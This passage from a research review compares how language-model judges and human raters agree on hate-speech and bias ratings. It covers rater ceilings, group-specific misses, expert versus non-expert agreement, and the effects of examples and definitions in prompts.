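Even a judge that perfectly predicted the whole population's view would then correlate with the panel at only about √0.77 = 0.88. Splitting each association's raters into two halves and correlating the halves' average ratings would show how close the models came to this limit.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) had models judge identical hateful sentences with only the target group changed. Two models missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and one model did the same for immigrants. These findings are compatible with the StereoTales result on gender, because StereoTales compares models with people, while the sentence test compares a model's treatment of one group with its treatment of others. A model could consider a link between women and office work more harmful than British raters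 do and still miss an insult to women that it would catch if the target were a religious group.

Agreement may also depend on the raters' expertise. On the JUDGE-BENCH datasets with graded scores, all the models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. However, the experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the tasks could also explain the gap. The models agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-written text, which matters for researchers who use a judge to score the output of a generation prompt.

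### Effects of definitions and examples on agreement

Four of these studies compared agreement with and without examples in the prompt.

| Study | Material | Result of adding examples |
|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues, first version | Five datasets, none on hate speech | Average points rose in 14 of 20 comparisons |
| Omar and colleagues | 20 datasets, a few on abuse or safety | Passes fell from 75 to 71 out of 201 |
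| Bavaresco and colleagues | 20 datasets, a few on toxicity or safety | No systematic improvement |
| Liu and Chu | Four datasets of social bias | No improvement |

The first row is less of an exception than it appears. Calderon and colleagues put four random examples in the prompt, each with the human raters' label or score. About four fifths of the total improvement came from SummEval, where people mostly gave top scores for consistency and the models didn't. The examples showed the models how people used the scale. On the other four datasets, the average gain was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

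Individual models changed more than the near-tie in the second row suggests. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets instead of 13, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 5 of its 17 datasets instead of 7. A majority vote across several prompts produced 83 passes out of 201, more than any single prompt. These totals cover tasks as different as spotting irony and describing images, so they don't show how examples affect judgments of hate speech in particular.

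The evidence on definitions is more limited. Bavaresco and colleagues and Le Jeune and colleagues gave the models the same instructions that people had received, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much the instructions helped. Hasan and colleagues compared four prompts, from a one-line request to detailed instructions with an example. The prompts differed in the amount of instruction, the layout and the use of an example, so a difference in results between the first and last can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

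Giving a model judge a definition should raise its agreement with human raters only if the raters applied the same definition. The published wording can leave out part of what raters applied, as with Tai and Li's codebook on European summits. The fairest human baseline for a prompted judge is therefore a person who has read the same definition and sees the same text, with no extra links or images.

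An extension of Röttger and colleagues' experiment with three groups of raters could test whether a model judge follows the definition in its prompt. A researcher could give the judge each group's instructions in turn (no definition, a short one or detailed guidelines) and compare its labels under each prompt with those of each group, leaving out one rater at a time. A judge that follows definitions should agree best with the group that had the same instructions. If its labels hardly change between prompts, its agreement with any of the groups comes from the concept of hate speech it already had.
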